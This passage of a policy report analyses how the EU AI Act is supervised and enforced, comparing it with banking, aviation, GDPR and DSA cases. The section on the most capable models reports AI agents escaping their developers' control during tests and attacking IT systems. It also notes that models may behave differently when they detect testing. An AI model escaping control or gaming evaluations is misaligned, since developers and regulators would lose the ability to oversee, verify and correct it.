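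The requirements for high-risk systems haven't taken effect, so they can only have slowed anyone down through preparation and fear of what is coming. Draghi's report also attributes Europe's weak growth in technology to fragmented markets, expensive energy and a shortage of investment. The EU has already given these critics much of what they wanted. Agustín Reyna of the consumer organisation BEUC called the proposed amendments deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which experts and campaign groups sent before the final negotiations, said the proposal went far beyond the technical changes the Commission had promised.

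The complaint also confuses cost with control. The software firm could spend heavily on documents that no official ever reads. The firm would then be right that the Act is a burden, but the state would hardly be supervising it, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue.

### Too little control over the most capable models

In November 2026, three non-profit groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state and government meet. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, joined them. They argued that systemic risk had changed drastically during the year. They said that the latest models, led by Anthropic's Mythos, had acquired dangerous hacking abilities, and that AI systems had escaped their developers' control and attacked European IT systems.

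As Uuk summarises the letter, its main complaint is that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories asked EU leaders to:

- have the Commission follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market;
- build the capacity to verify providers' claims, for instance about computing power and test results;
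- support a Technology Stability Board for AI, an international body that Canada had proposed.

They also argued that these steps would benefit European companies.

It is easier to imagine verifying a provider's claims about compute than most of its other claims. Suppose a provider declares 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold for systemic risk. If the data centre's records show 10,000 chips of the kind described earlier running at half speed for 84 days, the real total is about four times as high. Test results are harder to check. An evaluator can repeat a test, but a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

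Others would require a licence. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. A licensing system would keep a model off the market until officials finish examining it, whereas the AI Act lets it stay on sale while they investigate, unless they order otherwise.

Licensing wouldn't by itself solve the problem the letter describes. The same few experts would have to judge the same evidence, with a company waiting to launch. A licence to sell a model in the EU also wouldn't cover a test in California, and the OpenAI and Anthropic agents escaped during tests. The AI Office already has the legal right to examine a model's weights and infrastructure, so the signatories were reasonable to ask for capacity and enforcement before new powers.

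Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called in September for pacing the most advanced models, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The AI Office can restrict a particular model it considers dangerous, but the Act doesn't let it limit the pace of the whole industry.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts that nobody knows yet.

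| Question of fact | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| How often do companies' own assessments miss serious faults? | Official tests of a random sample of tools |
| Will authorities use their powers? | Yearly counts of inspections, orders and fines |
| Can the AI Office check what model providers declare? | Attempts to repeat the providers' tests with full access |
| Do the rules hold European companies back? | Comparisons of similar firms inside and outside the high-risk category |

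Other disputes would remain even if everyone had these figures. Suppose authorities test 100 hiring tools in 2028, find serious bias in 20 and have all 20 corrected. Someone who thinks supervision means finding and fixing faults would call this a success, while someone who thinks it means protecting people's rights would point out that the 20 tools had already rejected thousands of applicants.

People also disagree about whether a power counts as government supervision before anyone uses it, and whether a private assessor can stand in for the state. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius could agree with the Commission on what every article of the Act says and still describe the Act differently, because they give different weight to what happens before and after a system is sold.

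### How banks and aircraft compare

Banking and aviation are useful comparisons because companies in both do most of the technical work themselves, yet nearly everyone accepts that the state supervises them. The table applies the five questions posed at the start to a hiring tool, a model with systemic risk, a large euro-area bank and a new airliner.

| | Hiring tool | Most capable models | Large bank | Airliner |
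|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the rules apply? | The provider, but an authority can overrule it | The provider estimates compute; the Commission can designate a model | The supervisor, through the licence | The aviation authority |
| Must an authority approve first? | No | No | Yes for the bank, no for most of its products | Yes, for the design |
| What does it learn without asking? | Registration and incident reports | Notification, incident reports and, from signatories of the Code, safety reports | Detailed financial figures, usually every quarter | Test evidence, major design changes and safety incidents |
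| Can it inspect on its own initiative? | Yes | Yes, with conditions on testing the model | Yes, and a permanent team follows each bank | Yes |
| Can it order changes and punish? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it can remove managers | Yes, and it can ground the fleet |

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises more than 100 of the largest banks. Some of them write their own mathematical models to calculate how much capital they need against losses. A bank can't use its model for this purpose until the ECB approves it, and the ECB can demand more capital if it finds the model too optimistic. This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind. Under a similar rule for AI, a provider would write its own safety framework but need the AI Office's approval for the limits in it.

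Aircraft certification shows that approval is unreliable when the examination behind it is poor. The American aviation authority let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the authority had delegated too much. Still, authorities around the world could ground the whole fleet within days because they knew where every aircraft was. A market surveillance authority has no comparable list of the shops that use a hiring tool.

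These industries differ most from AI in the second row of the table. The third row may matter almost as much in practice, since a bank supervisor can notice a problem in the regular figures before anybody complains.

### What happened under the data protection law

Several earlier EU laws gave authorities strong powers over technology companies, and two of them are especially useful for comparison. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The Digital Services Act (DSA), on online platforms, allows up to 6%. These are some of the best-known cases:

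| Law and case | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR: Google's consent for advertising, France | Complaints, May 2018 | €50 million fine, January 2019 | 8 months |
| GDPR: WhatsApp's privacy information, Ireland | Inquiry, December 2018 | €225 million fine, September 2021 | 2 years 9 months |
| GDPR: advertising on Facebook and Instagram, Ireland | Complaints, May 2018 | €390 million in fines, January 2023 | 4 years 7 months |
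| GDPR: Facebook's data transfers to America, Ireland | Inquiry, August 2020 | €1.2 billion fine, May 2023 | 2 years 9 months |
| DSA: TikTok Lite's rewards for watching videos | Proceedings, April 2024 | Binding commitments, August 2024 | 3½ months |
| DSA: X's blue ticks, advertising records and data access | Proceedings, December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 2 years |
| DSA: scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram | Proceedings, April 2024 | Preliminary finding, December 2026 | 2 years 7 months so far |

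By January 2026, GDPR fines added up to more than €7 billion, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Ireland imposed over half of that, because the GDPR gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters, and for many American technology companies that is Ireland. Other countries' authorities often thought Ireland too lenient. It had proposed no fine in the data transfer case, and a fine of €30 million to €50 million in the WhatsApp case before the other authorities forced it higher.

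The privacy group noyb calculated from official figures for 2018 to 2023 that only about 1.3% of cases ended in a fine. The maximum fine is therefore a poor guide to what happens in an ordinary case. The low rate doesn't prove that authorities failed, because many complaints are minor and companies settle others by giving people what they asked for.

Orders had mixed results too. In January 2023, Ireland gave Meta three months to find a lawful basis for its personalised advertising. Meta first switched to another legal argument. It did not start asking users to consent or pay until November, five and a half years after the complaints, and by then Norway had imposed daily fines. Meta never had to carry out the order to stop sending data to America, because a new EU-US agreement made the transfers lawful before the deadline.

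Between 2022 and 2024, France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands imposed about €95 million in fines and penalties on Clearview AI, an American company that built a face database from online photographs. noyb says the company has ignored European authorities. Clearview has no offices in the EU and no assets there for them to seize.

Italy's data protection authority got the fastest result. On 30 March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy and brought it back four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. Because OpenAI wanted to return to the Italian market, a single national authority could get changes in a month that a fine might not have achieved in years.

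### What happened under the Digital Services Act

The Commission itself enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, as it enforces the AI Act against model providers. It got its quickest result from TikTok, which rewarded people for watching videos in the TikTok Lite app. When the Commission threatened to suspend the rewards programme, TikTok withdrew it within days. A binding promise not to bring it back followed 105 days after the case began. The programme was new and TikTok could easily do without it.

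X resisted for longer. On 15 July 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the case, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the breaches (Satellifacts, *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*, 2026). X is still fighting the fine in court, and the US government has announced it will join the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Nearly half the companies under the DSA's strictest rules aren't American, as Peers (2026) points out in *Digital Services Act*, although American officials often describe enforcement like this as an attack on American business.

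The case about scam advertisements is the most relevant to AI, because it concerns how well a company assessed its own risks. Very large platforms must assess their systemic risks every year and pay for an independent audit. They must publish both, but Scott and Jahangir found the documents so long and legalistic that they built a search tool for them (*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026). The AI Act requires no yearly public audit of the ranking tool or of a general-purpose model.

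On 3 December, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) stated that millions of scam advertisements had appeared billions of times in the EU, and that this risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. The finding isn't final, and Meta can still defend itself. If the Commission is right, a company can describe a risk to its regulator year after year without fixing it.

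### How far these cases carry over to the AI Act

The DSA is the better guide to how the AI Office will treat model providers, because the Commission enforces both laws against companies of similar size and can settle cases through commitments. A disputed case will probably take two years or more. If the Commission opened proceedings against OpenAI in January 2027 and they lasted as long as those against X, a fine would come in January 2029, after OpenAI had replaced the model many times. A company is likely to give in sooner when the change is cheap or when it could lose access to the market.

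The GDPR is a closer comparison for hiring tools and other systems under national authorities, and it suggests that results will differ a lot between countries. But one slow authority should do less damage under the AI Act, because no single country takes the lead on the software firm's tool. Any national authority can act on its own territory, as Italy did with ChatGPT. This advantage doesn't extend to systems that only the AI Office supervises.

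However, authorities may face less pressure to open cases under the AI Act than under the GDPR. Campaigners started several of the largest GDPR cases with complaints, and could go to court if an authority failed to act on them. The AI Act gives a rejected applicant no such right.

Neither record helps much in predicting how the Commission would use its emergency powers against a dangerous model. Nearly all the famous cases involved very large companies, so they are a poor guide to how a software firm with 1,000 staff would be treated. Lists of cases also leave out companies that fixed a product because they feared a case against them. If there are many such companies, judging the two laws by their fines understates how well they have worked.
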